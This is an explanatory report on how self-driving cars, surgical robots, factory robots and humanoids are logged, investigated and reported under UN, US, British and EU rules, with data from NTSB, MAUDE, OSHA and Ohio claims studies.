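In June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle regulation adopted the first global rules for fully self-driving vehicles. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* describes two votes on the same day, one under each of two international agreements. More than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement took part in the first vote and approved the rules unanimously. If one of these countries approves a vehicle, the others accept it without further checks. The United States, China and Canada belong only to a 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. They were among 13 countries that voted for the rules under it.

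UN Regulation 185, the version under the 1958 agreement, was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties of the draft on 30 July and gave them six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless at least 13 of the 62 parties (more than a fifth) object.

The version under the 1998 agreement does not change any country's law by itself. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) predicts that the United States will almost certainly not write it into its regulations, though it may influence American officials and manufacturers. NHTSA is working on voluntary guidance instead and is taking comments until July 2027. Possible topics include how vehicles should behave after a crash and what data companies should record and report.

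Governments have little experience of testing driverless cars, and the new rules contain few fixed tests. The manufacturer must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, and run an audited system for managing safety throughout the vehicle's life. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on these methods and on monitoring vehicles in service than on pass-or-fail tests. Monitoring therefore matters more than it does for an ordinary car part, because it may be the first real test of the manufacturer's argument.

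The manufacturer must monitor its vehicles on the road, investigate safety-relevant occurrences and report them to the authorities. It should use what it learns to correct its hazard assessment. Guidance to accompany the rules includes templates for short-term and periodic reports, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*. A proposed addition from May 2026, also on GlobalAutoRegs, would have manufacturers analyse every occurrence but let them close a case without corrective action. This seems reasonable, since many occurrences will turn out to be harmless, but an authority would need to see the analysis to judge whether the manufacturer was right to close the case.

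Vehicles under the new rules also need a recorder, which should capture much more than the one in a lane-keeping car. Chen and Hynd describe a design in which certain events, such as a collision or the start of an automatic fallback, make the recorder save detailed measurements as well as a time-stamped entry. They asked collision investigators which data were essential and which were only desirable, and checked the selection against hypothetical accidents. In April 2026, the UN group responsible for recorders agreed to require images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)).

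Images from those 14 seconds would have been useful in the Cruise case. If the collision had triggered the recorder, they would have covered most of the dragging, though they would have ended nearly two seconds before the car's final stop. They would be less useful for a long halt, because they would show how it began but not what happened around the car over the next 40 minutes. A robotaxi waiting at a dark traffic light for a remote assistant's answer might not trigger the recorder, since it has neither collided nor begun a fallback.

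Draft guidance would also let people in the vehicle see on its display when the automated system was switched on and off, though privacy law may limit access to the exact times. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* adds that the data must be retrievable through a publicly available standard, whether the manufacturer stores them in the vehicle or elsewhere, so an investigator should not need the manufacturer's own software to read them.

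### What the drafters still have to settle

The UN's experts met in Sydney in October 2026 to plan the next phase of the rules, and several of their working papers deal with halts. A British paper discusses what the recorder should store, and what the manufacturer should report, after a vehicle reaches a mitigated risk condition, the new rules' term for the stopped state that other rules call a minimal risk condition. So four months after the vote, the experts had not fully settled how to document these stops.

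According to summaries of the papers on GlobalAutoRegs, Britain also found that the rules do not specify how a system may be reactivated once a fault has cleared, and that the definition of a "critical occurrence" is logically inconsistent. The recorder provisions omit remote termination, which means disabling the automated system from a distance. A company might do this to its whole fleet after discovering a dangerous fault. Without a record of the command, an investigator might look for a defect in each car, unaware that the company had ordered the shutdown.

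The European Commission proposed that manufacturers prepare an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures. Such a plan would have been useful in Wuhan and during the San Francisco blackout. The Commission also wants measurable criteria for deciding which occurrences count, including thresholds for the change in a vehicle's speed during a collision. Those thresholds would make crash reports easier to compare but would not capture a halt without a collision.

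The same problem affects the indicators that the Commission is testing as early warnings. It used data on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes to test how well simple measurements distinguish crashes from normal driving. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and the time left before a collision scored 0.832, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Both measures work well for detecting cars that follow too closely, but a robotaxi stopped in an empty lane has plenty of space ahead and would look safe by both, even while it blocks an ambulance. A useful indicator for halts would have to include how long the car is stopped and where.

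Some companies now use a single AI model for the whole driving task, from interpreting camera images to choosing a manoeuvre. Such a model has no separate step at which it classifies an obstacle and decides to brake, so even a complete recording may not show why the vehicle stopped. Japan raised this problem and wants the experts to consider whether these systems need their own requirements.

### Britain's inspectors

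If a manufacturer records, analyses and reports an event itself, the authorities may need someone else to check the result. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* provides for statutory inspectors to do this. Their main purpose is to identify, understand and reduce the risks of harm from authorised automated vehicles on roads in Great Britain. Like Britain's rail investigators and aviation investigators under Annex 13, they have no role in establishing blame or liability.

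Under section 63 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, an inspector may require anyone to provide information, objects or other material if the inspector considers it necessary for an investigation. This wording appears broad enough to cover data on a company's servers, such as a remote assistant's replies to a car, which the car's recorder might not contain. The inspector may also forbid people to access, move or alter particular evidence. After a failure on the Cambrian railway line in Wales, staff deleted the database that investigators later needed. Such an order could have preserved it, but only if an inspector had heard of the failure within hours.

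UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Bill Explanatory Notes* (2023) list further powers over premises and road traffic, offences of impeding an investigation, and a report of the findings. Inspectors can recommend changes to make automated vehicles safer. Their purpose is not to establish liability, so a court deciding who should pay for an injury would have to reach its own conclusion. The court might well want the same recorder data, which in Britain could help show whether the company or the person in the car was responsible.

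Section 57 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* also creates a new cause of halts. It lets a police officer, or anyone else with the power to order a driver to stop, give the same order to an automated vehicle by any signal that its equipment can reasonably be expected to receive. The UN's list for lane-keeping cars has no entry for such an order, so an investigator might find it hard to distinguish a car that obeyed a police officer from one that stopped because it misread a pedestrian's wave.

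The government does not seem to have appointed any inspectors yet. The official online version of the act marks section 61, which sets out their purpose, as prospective, meaning that it is not in force. Shoosmiths' *Beyond the green light*, a law firm's summary of a government consultation, describes the investigation body as a proposal modelled on the existing air, rail and marine branches. The government was still asking what skills its staff would need. Until it appoints inspectors, the police are mainly responsible for investigating serious crashes, which includes finding out whether somebody committed an offence.

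### What an independent investigation can add

The United States already has an independent body that can investigate automated vehicles, the NTSB. It is best known for its work on air crashes, but it also selects a small number of road accidents to investigate each year. It determines the probable cause and recommends changes, but it cannot order a recall, which is NHTSA's power.

One of the board's completed investigations concerned a driverless shuttle in Las Vegas that stopped for a reversing lorry in November 2017. The lorry kept coming and hit it at low speed. The city said that the shuttle had done what it was supposed to do by stopping. The NTSB's list of *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* shows that it also examined the shuttle's operating procedures and how the organisers had designed and approved the trial. It found that the lorry driver had caused the collision, but also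 that the attendant on board had not been in a position to take manual control, because the hand controller was in a storage compartment. The shuttle's log could be used to confirm that it had stopped correctly, but not that nobody could quickly move it out of the way.

More recently, Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after Texas officials counted at least 19 times that school year when its robotaxis illegally passed school buses that had stopped to let children on or off, according to Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). After an earlier incident of this kind, Waymo had said that it had updated the software and that more updates were coming, according to The Truth About Cars' *NHTSA Investigating Waymo Self-Driving Cabs After School Bus Incident*.

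On 12 January 2026, about a month after the recall, another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin while children were getting on. The NTSB published its first findings seven weeks later in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) reports that a mistake by remote assistance had allowed the car to pass the bus. Waymo had earlier described the problem as a software one, but those statements concerned other incidents and do not contradict the NTSB. The finding means that a remedy also has to cover remote assistance, because better software in the car may not prevent a violation if a person elsewhere can still give it the wrong answer.

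Nothing in the reports suggests that the Austin car hit anyone. Without a crash, the federal crash order would not have required Waymo to report the incident, and nothing would have triggered a crash recorder to save data. A recorder like the one in lane-keeping cars might have shown only that the automated system was on. Evidence of the assistant's mistake would have been in the company's records, so an investigator's power to demand them matters as much as the recorder.

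The NTSB's findings are preliminary. The board also depends on the company for some of its evidence. Waymo is a formal party to another of its investigations, into a robotaxi that struck a nine-year-old pedestrian in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. This gives investigators access to people who understand the system, but it involves a company with an interest in the outcome. The board writes the final report itself, and US law keeps that report out of civil lawsuits for damages, although courts may use the investigators' factual findings.

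Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects a final report to take 12 to 24 months. Waymo may change its software many times before then. NHTSA can act sooner. The NTSB noted that NHTSA opened its own inquiry into the Santa Monica crash five days after the crash. In the school bus cases, NHTSA's investigation and the recall came first, but the recall failed to stop the violations, and only then did the NTSB identify the remote assistance error.

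## Reports of malfunctions in surgery and of injuries in factories

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, collects reports of malfunctions that could cause serious harm if they happened again. A manufacturer may therefore have to report that a surgical robot froze during an operation, even if the patient was unharmed. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, collects reports of severe harm that has already happened. An employer does not have to notify OSHA if a factory robot breaks a worker's arm and the hospital sends the worker home the same day.

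### What the maker of a surgical robot must report

The FDA first published its device reporting rule in September 1984. The current text, in eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, gives a manufacturer 30 calendar days to report after learning from any source that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The same deadline applies to a malfunction that harmed nobody but would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again. *21 CFR Part 803*, rapath's summary of the regulation, defines a malfunction as any failure of a device to meet its specifications or perform as intended.

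A surgical robot's arms may lock while the surgeon is stitching, until a restart frees them a minute later. The manufacturer then has to judge whether another lock-up, perhaps while an artery is bleeding, would be likely to seriously injure the patient. British railway companies judge near misses in a similar way, so in both systems the company that may be at fault makes the first assessment.

The manufacturer must also investigate each event and evaluate its cause, which California does not require for an immobilised robotaxi. Its report must include any information it could get by contacting the hospital or testing the device. If any information is missing, the manufacturer must explain why and send it later. The deadline is reduced to five working days if the event requires action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, under eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer,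 in which circumstances must I submit*.

Hospitals have a narrower reporting duty than manufacturers. The FDA requires them to report deaths and serious injuries, but not malfunctions. A manufacturer may therefore hear about a harmless lock-up only if hospital staff choose to call or the robot transmits its own data.

The FDA publishes reports in MAUDE, a database that anyone can search, unlike Europe's aviation repository. According to RAPS (2024), a professional association for regulatory specialists, the agency receives more than two million reports a year, mostly of malfunctions, covering all kinds of devices.

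### When the robot stops mid-operation

Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016), in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, searched more than 2.9 million MAUDE records from 2000 to 2013 for reports about surgical robots. Their software found the reports by device and manufacturer name, removed duplicates, and analysed the written descriptions using dictionaries of surgical terms and a set of grammatical rules that could, for instance, recognise negation. The researchers checked the results by hand.

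They found 10,624 reports, of which 8,061 concerned malfunctions, 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths. The other 1,028 had a different label or none. A report of a death does not mean the robot caused it. Of the 86 deaths reported up to 2012, half were reported as resulting from the inherent risks of surgery, and almost a third were reported without a cause.

In 1,104 reports, the surgical team restarted the robot, switched to ordinary surgery, postponed the operation, or did more than one of these. The table shows the main problems. A report can appear in several rows, and the last row also includes problems not listed.

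| Problem | Reports | Robot restarted | Switched to ordinary surgery | Postponed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System errors | 536 | 231 | 330 | 133 |
| Lost or blurred video | 275 | 53 | 145 | 94 |
| Instruments moving without a command, or not working | 1,078 | 31 | 93 | 21 |
| Broken pieces falling into the patient | 1,557 | 3 | 38 | 5 |
| Damaged tip covers or electrical sparks | 1,111 | 2 | 18 | 0 |
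| All reports | 10,624 | 334 | 780 | 270 |

System errors in surgical robots are the closest equivalent to protective stops in factory robots. The surgical robot's safety mechanisms raise them when they detect a problem that the robot cannot recover from by itself. If the error is recoverable, the surgical team can restart the robot; otherwise, the team has to finish without it or postpone the operation. System errors appear in only 5% of the reports but in 69% of those that mention a restart.

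Reporters classed 468 of the 536 system errors as "Other" and 44 as malfunctions, perhaps because the robot had stopped itself as designed. A search of MAUDE for malfunctions alone would therefore miss most of these halts.

The total of 1,104 also leaves out many shorter interruptions. When a piece of an instrument broke off inside a patient, the team nearly always paused to look for it, but most of these pauses did not lead to a restart, a switch or a postponement.

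In one report, a robot halted during heart or chest surgery after an electronic component failed and caused a non-recoverable error. The surgeon decided to operate the robot's camera by hand instead of switching to ordinary surgery. The operation became very long, the carbon dioxide that keeps the surgical space open escaped, and the patient was injured. Alemzadeh and colleagues found that inadequate training and troubleshooting procedures also contributed. The robot's log could have recorded which component failed, but not why the team continued.

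### How often it happens

Like the federal crash data on automated vehicles, MAUDE does not record how much the machines are used. Alemzadeh and colleagues therefore took the number of US operations from the manufacturer's annual reports and investor presentations, and for some years had to measure the bars in its graphs. They estimated about 1.75 million operations, which gives roughly six reports per 1,000 operations.

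The rate of reports averaged about 550 per 100,000 operations between 2004 and 2011 and reached about 1,000 in 2013. But reported injuries and deaths stayed at around 83 per 100,000 from 2007 onwards, so the robots had probably not become twice as dangerous. The increase may instead reflect the manufacturer's 2012 change to its reporting practices, mostly for broken instrument cables, and the concerns that the FDA and the press raised about robotic surgery in early 2013.

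The rate of switching to ordinary surgery also varies with the type of operation. Teams switched in about 90 of every 100,000 heart, chest, head and neck operations, compared with 29 in gynaecology, urology and general surgery. A hospital that takes on difficult operations could therefore look worse than another that uses the same robot.

Two newer sources cover the da Vinci, a widely used surgical robot made by Intuitive Surgical. *Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery* (Hsieh and Huang, 2025) found 66,651 MAUDE reports from January 2015 to June 2025. *Robotic Surgery and Patient Safety* (Pham, 2025) summarises a conference talk by the surgeon Marco Paciotti, who used Intuitive's own records of all 1,835,192 operations performed worldwide in 2022 with the da Vinci X and Xi models.

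The table gives rates per 100,000 operations.

| Source | Reports or problems | Switched to ordinary surgery | Aborted or postponed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAUDE, 2000–2013 (Alemzadeh and colleagues) | 609 reports | 45 | 15 |
| MAUDE, 2015 to mid-2025 (Hsieh and Huang) | 420 reports | 22 | 2 |
| Intuitive's records, 2022 (Pham) | 2,450 operations with a system alert | 50 | 70 |
| Average of earlier hospital studies (Alemzadeh and colleagues) | 3,000 malfunctions | 900 | Not given |

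Intuitive's records contain more than 30 times as many aborted cases per 100,000 operations as the recent MAUDE reports. The comparison is rough because the years and robot models differ, and Intuitive may have counted cases that surgeons aborted for reasons unrelated to the robot. Even so, MAUDE probably misses most aborted cases.

About 45,000 operations in 2022 had at least one alert, and roughly 95% of these must have ended with the robot still in use. Not every alert stops the robot, and many would not meet the FDA's reporting threshold. But the company's records contain far more events than outsiders reported, as was also the case with Waymo during the San Francisco blackout.

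Paciotti could calculate rates because Intuitive's records also include the 97.55% of operations without an alert. He concluded that the two models are safe and reliable. The low rates of aborted and converted operations support this conclusion only for halts, because they do not measure injuries. The data also come from Intuitive, which makes both models.

The hospital studies suggest much higher rates. Hospitals may have counted problems too minor to report to the FDA, and hospitals that had more trouble may have been more likely to publish. *Robotic-Assisted Spinal Instrumentation from C1 to S1*, from a British neurosurgical centre, reports that teams abandoned the robot in 5.1% of cases, although it malfunctioned in only 2.1%. Teams must therefore have abandoned it for other reasons in some cases, and a reporting rule that covers only malfunctions and injuries would miss those cases.

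The fall in MAUDE reports from 609 to 420 per 100,000 operations may not be real either. Alemzadeh and colleagues divided the number of reports by the number of US operations. Hsieh and Huang divided by 15.9 million operations, about 1.5 million a year, which looks like a worldwide total given Paciotti's figure for 2022. If events outside the United States are less likely to reach the FDA, dividing by worldwide operations makes the rate look lower.

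Hsieh and Huang also found that the da Vinci SP, which works through a single incision, had about 30 times the rate of reported injuries of the X and Xi models, but only about six times the rate of reported deaths. Surgeons may use the SP for different patients, or report problems with it more readily. Deaths are harder to overlook than injuries, so the ratio for deaths is probably the better guide to the SP's relative risk, though differences between patients may affect it too.

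### Reports kept from public view

For almost two decades from 2000, the FDA let makers of certain devices report injuries and malfunctions in periodic spreadsheets instead of individually. The aim was reasonable, because staff were reviewing thousands of reports a month, many of them nearly identical. But the spreadsheets went into a database that the public could not see, so outsiders could not count those reports in MAUDE. According to KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, MAUDE received 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers in 2016, while the hidden database received nearly 10,000 malfunction reports.

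The da Vinci had a different exemption, for injuries alleged in lawsuits. Its manufacturer filed one public report and sent the FDA a spreadsheet of about 1,400 alleged injuries, some dating from 2004. Anyone counting reports in MAUDE would have counted these as one injury. Alemzadeh and colleagues had found 1,391 injuries in 14 years of reports. The spreadsheet might have greatly increased that total, although some injuries may have been in both and some of the allegations may be untrue. Alemzadeh told KFF Health News that she had not known about the exemption.

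After the investigation, the FDA released the hidden database, which contained 5.7 million incidents, in June 2019, according to KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database*. Manufacturers of eligible devices may still summarise malfunctions, but the summaries now appear in MAUDE. Under the FDA's *Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program*, each summary covers one combination of brand, model and problem type and gives the number of malfunctions. Deaths and serious injuries still require individual reports.

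A public summary is a clear improvement, but a quarterly total would not show that one faulty update had stopped 30 devices on the same morning.

### One software fault in four categories

Categories can also separate reports of the same fault. *Failure modes of robotic-assisted arthroplasty platforms in Australia* (Rowe and Rowe, 2026) covers 140 reports about robots and navigation systems for hip and knee replacements. Between January and April 2025, 11 reports described the same fault in one system. Its software failed to warn the surgeon when a planned cut risked notching the thigh bone, which makes a later fracture more likely. Five of these reports were classed under protective measures, three under software, two under output and one under mechanical failure.

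Rowe and Rowe could connect these reports only by reading the descriptions. For another robot, they found 27 reports, spread over eight categories, of bone cuts that differed from the plan. A halt log would not reveal either problem, because the machine did not stop. In eight reports about an older navigation system, the display showed a result that did not match the patient's bones, and no error message appeared.

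Companies submitted 137 of the 140 reports and healthcare services only three. Since March 2026, Australian healthcare facilities have also had to report, which will probably raise the total.

### What employers must report to OSHA

American employers must report a worker's death to OSHA within eight hours, and an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospitalization within 24 hours. Under eCFR's *Reporting fatalities, hospitalizations, amputations, and losses of an eye*, these periods start when the employer learns of the outcome and that it was work-related. Employers must report a death only if it occurs within 30 days of the accident, and the other outcomes only if they occur within 24 hours of it. Even small firms that do not have to keep injury records must report, according to OSHA's *Reporting Fatalities and Severe Injuries/Illnesses*.

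These deadlines are much shorter than the FDA's 30 days, which gives inspectors a better chance of seeing the robot before anyone repairs or restarts it. But the threshold for reporting is high. A hospital stay counts only if the hospital formally admits the worker for treatment, so a night under observation does not count. The definition of amputation is broader and includes a lost fingertip, even without bone loss.

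The employer gives the name of the business, the place and time, the type of outcome, the number and names of the workers affected, a contact person and a brief description. The description may mention a robot, but the employer does not have to identify its model or software version, or say whether it had power.

Most accidents on public roads are exempt from OSHA reporting. If a robotaxi's test driver goes to hospital after a crash on a city street, the employer need not tell OSHA, although the federal crash order for automated vehicles may require a report to NHTSA.

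### Seventy-seven accidents in eight years

*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) found 77 robot accidents in OSHA's severe injury reports from 2015 to 2022. Of these, 54 involved stationary robots and caused 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. The other 23 involved mobile robots and caused 27 injuries, mainly fractures of the legs and feet.

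The researchers searched the descriptions for patterns in what the workers were doing, what set off each accident and what contributed to it. They concluded that workplaces need guards, and collision-avoidance systems that can detect a single hand or foot. They also called for more structured and detailed descriptions.

Injury claims from Ohio suggest how many injuries a severe-injury threshold excludes. *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) searched the state's insurance data for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "AGV" (automated guided vehicle). Three reviewers read each of the 2,399 results, and the team kept 1,076 as robot-related. That is about 54 a year in one state, compared with fewer than ten a year in the OSHA reports.

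The comparison is loose, because the periods differ and the Ohio claims include strained backs and falls. But in 85% of the Ohio claims, the worker needed only medical care or missed no more than a week of work. Most of these injuries would probably not have met OSHA's threshold. Amputations were prominent in the OSHA reports but were the diagnosis in fewer than five Ohio claims. A safety engineer who read only the OSHA reports might concentrate on fingers and overlook the far more common cuts, bruises and sprains.

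Even the Ohio claims include little about the state of the robot. Each description is one to three sentences long. In 55% of claims, the reviewers could not tell whether the robot was in a cage, and in 33% they could not tell whether it had power. In 19%, the robot had no power, so cutting the power does not remove every hazard. Workers can still trip over a robot, for example, or strain their backs lifting a part of it.

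In one claim, a worker reached under an automated guided vehicle for a safety switch, and a wheel ran over his hand. A log could show whether the vehicle had been in a protective stop and what made it move. Without a log, an investigator might not know whether to redesign the switch or the restart procedure.

Claims fell by 51% over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues think better safety standards may have contributed, but they could not calculate a claim rate because they had no reliable count of workers. Their data also exclude most very large employers, which tend to insure themselves, and workers who did not file a claim, for example because they feared retaliation.

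Researchers have to search injury records for keywords because robot injuries have had no code of their own. Claims Journal (2019) quoted the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research institute, as saying that the lack of standard codes made it hard to know how often these injuries happen. Counts of deaths also differ. Suresh and colleagues cite 41 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2017, while *OSHA Updates the Safety Guidance for Industrial Robots*, an article by the law firm Orr & Reno, cites NIOSH research that found 61 between 1992 and 2015. The count for the longer period is lower, possibly because the two counts defined a robot differently.

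Investigators in Washington state examine some robot accidents more closely, finding cases by searching injury data and field inspectors' reports, according to CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*. Their recommendations have included proximity alarms and a second person to watch over the operator. These investigations can explain a single accident far better than OSHA's eight items can, but they begin only after someone has been hurt and the right keyword has appeared in a record.

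### What an injury threshold leaves out

The invented cases below show how both rules apply to similar events. The person involved is a patient in the middle column and a worker in the last column.

| What the robot arm does | Surgical robot: manufacturer reports to the FDA | Factory robot: employer reports to OSHA |
|---|---|---|
| Stops because a sensor works as intended, then resumes | No | No |
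| Moves without a command and narrowly misses someone | Within 30 days, if a repeat would be likely to cause serious injury | No |
| Breaks someone's arm; the hospital sets it and sends the person home | Within 30 days | No |
| The same, but the hospital admits the person for surgery that evening | Within 30 days | Within 24 hours |
| Kills someone | Within 30 days | Within eight hours |

Suppose a light curtain stops a factory robot arm 40 times a shift because boxes stick out into the beam, and a supervisor bypasses the curtain to keep production going. A month later the arm narrowly misses a technician's head. A month after that, it crushes another worker's hand and she loses a finger. OSHA receives a report only of the amputation, and may not learn about the protective stops, the bypass or the near miss unless an inspector asks.

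The robot's log could have given a warning two months earlier. If protective stops fall from 40 a shift to zero overnight, someone may have disabled the sensor, even though the change looks like an improvement. A factory could set its software to alert a safety manager to sudden drops as well as sudden rises.

OSHA would do better to adopt the FDA's test than to require a report of every protective stop. Employers would report a malfunction or a bypassed safeguard if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury, and keep ordinary stops in their own logs. Factory arms stop many times a day for good reasons, and California dropped its disengagement reports partly because so many were routine. The test would still depend on honest judgement, and an employer might not want to report its own supervisor.

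Another advantage of the FDA's rule is that the manufacturer receives reports about one type of robot from many hospitals. OSHA's rule applies only to employers, so if the same model of robot arm restarts unexpectedly in five factories owned by different companies, its manufacturer may not hear of all five cases.

### Humanoids at work

OSHA's rule covers humanoid robots as it does any other machine at work, so an employer must report if a humanoid kills a worker or injures one who is then hospitalized for treatment. But existing studies provide little information about the humanoids now entering workplaces, because the OSHA reports that Sanders and colleagues examined end in 2022 and the Ohio claims end in 2020.

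Future studies that use Suresh and colleagues' list of search words might miss some of these accidents, because the list does not include "humanoid" or any brand of humanoid. A search would find a description that mentioned a "humanoid robot", but might miss one that gave only the product's name. A box on the OSHA form for the machine's type and model would solve this, and Suresh and colleagues suggest including the model number when reporting robot injuries.

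The threshold also fits humanoids poorly because they can fall over when they stop. The employer doesn't have to report a humanoid that falls in an empty aisle, or one that falls on a worker who needs stitches and then goes home. Past accidents with mobile robots mostly injured legs and feet, but a falling humanoid could hit someone's head, so the older data may be a poor guide.

*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, including avoiding collisions and handling hardware failures and falls. It also found that safety standards lag behind the technology, and that standards specific to humanoids are still in draft. In the meantime, employers could log every fall, what the robot was doing beforehand and how far away the nearest person was. If a robot fell ten times in a month with nobody nearby,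 the log would give them a reason to act before it fell on someone.

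## European Union law on logs, serious incidents and evidence

Suppose a company starts selling two humanoid robots in the European Union in February 2027, a heavy model that carries crates in warehouses and a lighter one that tidies private homes. From the first sale, the warehouse model will have to keep some records of its safety software, and anyone it injures will be able to ask a court for them. A duty to report serious incidents involving its AI should start only in August 2028, because the EU changed the timetable in the summer of 2026.

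| Applies from | Law | What it adds for the humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| 13 December 2024 | General Product Safety Regulation | The manufacturer reports accidents with the home model |
| 9 December 2026 | New Product Liability Directive | A court can order the manufacturer to disclose logs |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation | The warehouse model records software changes and some safety decisions |
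| 2 December 2027 | AI Act, for listed uses such as monitoring workers' performance | Logging and incident reports, but only if the robot has such a use |
| 2 August 2028 | AI requirements still to come under the Machinery Regulation | Logging and incident reports for AI on which safety depends |

### Accidents at home and evidence in court

The General Product Safety Regulation covers consumer products. If the home model kills someone or seriously harms their health, even temporarily, the manufacturer must notify the authorities of the country where it happened. It must do so without undue delay after learning of the accident, but the regulation sets no number of days. Importers and shops that hear of an accident must tell the manufacturer. A fall or a freeze on the stairs that harms no one is not an accident under the regulation.

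The Product Liability Directive covers products, including software, put on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a robot does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless, but must show that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury. This is difficult when the evidence is in the manufacturer's logs, so a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it has if the injured person shows that the claim is plausible. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present the data in an understandable form.

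If the manufacturer withholds the evidence, the court must presume that the robot was defective. The manufacturer can try to rebut this, and the injured person normally still has to prove that the defect caused the injury. According to the directive's preamble, the presumption also applies if a product lacks logging equipment that the law requires.

### What a machine must record

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006. Van der Zwaan (2026), an executive at the software company Solid Sands, notes that the change takes effect on 20 January 2027. Two clauses in section 1.2.1 of the regulation's Annex III deal with logs.

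One clause, which applies to machinery in general, requires a log of interventions and of every version of the safety software uploaded after the sale. The log must cover the five years after each upload. The machine must also be able to show at any time which safety software it is running, and must collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration, whether authorised or not. It should therefore have evidence if a supervisor disabled a light curtain in the settings, but probably not if he taped a mirror in front of the sensor.

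The regulation does not define "intervention". Because the neighbouring rules concern software, the term probably covers changing a speed limit but not pressing a reset button. A draft European standard on tracing logs and the collection of evidence, listed in iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* (2026), may make this clearer.

The other clause applies only to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with some autonomy. These machines must record data on the safety-related decisions of their software-based safety systems and keep the data for one year. The clause clearly covers a humanoid that keeps learning in the warehouse. If a robot's neural network never changes after the sale, the manufacturer could argue that the robot is not self-evolving, and the regulation's definitions do not settle the question. If that argument succeeded, the clause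 would not cover many of the robots whose decisions are hardest to explain.

Neither clause mentions halts. The table assumes that the second clause does apply to the warehouse model.

| Why the humanoid stops | Must there be a record? |
|---|---|
| Its safety software detects a person nearby | Yes, of the decision, for one year |
| The radio link fails and a watchdog timer stops the robot | Probably, if the timer is part of a software-based safety system |
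| A worker presses the emergency button | Unclear: the worker made the decision, but software has to bring the robot to a balanced standstill |
| Its planning software finds no way around a pallet | Probably not, because route planning is not a safety function |
| The battery runs flat | Probably not |
| A technician stops it to install new safety software | Yes, of the new version, for five years |

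Even where the answer is yes, the record may not show how long the robot was stopped or who restarted it, both of which a proper halt log would include. The regulation also does not make clear whether "data" on a decision includes what the sensors detected. Without an image, a log entry recording that the robot stopped for a person cannot confirm that a person was there. Storage costs give manufacturers a reason to interpret "data" narrowly. At the recording rates in the draft standard for robot recorders, a year of motor, sensor and decision data takes up about 16 gigabytes, while uncompressed pictures from a single camera take up nearly 1,000 gigabytes.

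The rules on stopping a machine are more detailed than those on recording the stop, and some suit humanoids poorly. After a normal stop, the machine must cut power to its motors, which would make a humanoid fall over. The manufacturer would have to rely on a separate provision for operational stops, which allows power to stay on if the system monitors the standstill. An emergency stop must work as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, and it may trigger protective movements, so the robot could presumably finish its step and put both feet on the ground.

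The Machinery Regulation covers near misses only as statistics. Every five years, EU countries must send the Commission data on accidents and serious near misses involving certain categories of machinery, which the Commission uses to decide which categories need stricter checks before sale. Manufacturers must alert the authorities if they believe a machine is dangerous, but they have no general duty to report individual near misses, so countries can pass on only the incidents that someone has told them about.

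### How the Omnibus changed the AI Act for machinery

The AI Act of 2024 has its own logging rules for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can recognise risks and monitor how the system performs. Under Article 19, the provider (usually the manufacturer) must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Article 14 requires that a person can halt the system in a safe state, with a stop button or something similar. For a humanoid, that state depends on balancing software that nobody can yet certify. Article 73 requires reports of serious incidents.

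These articles would have applied directly to AI on which a machine's safety depends. The European Union then amended the AI Act through its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The amendment postponed the requirements for high-risk AI in products by a year, to 2 August 2028. It postponed those for the sensitive uses that the AI Act lists separately, such as monitoring workers' performance, by 16 months, to 2 December 2027.

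The Omnibus also moved machinery from section A to section B of the AI Act's Annex I. The act's requirements apply directly to high-risk AI in section A products, such as lifts and toys, but hardly at all to AI in section B products, such as cars and aircraft. Therefore, none of the five articles will apply directly to the warehouse model unless it also has one of the listed uses.

Instead, the Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on logging, log retention, human oversight, monitoring after sale and incident reports. These must apply by 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and the Council have two months to object and can extend that by two more, so the Commission should aim to finish by the beginning of April 2028. For a little over 18 months before the August deadline, the warehouse model will have machinery logs but no AI incident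 reports.
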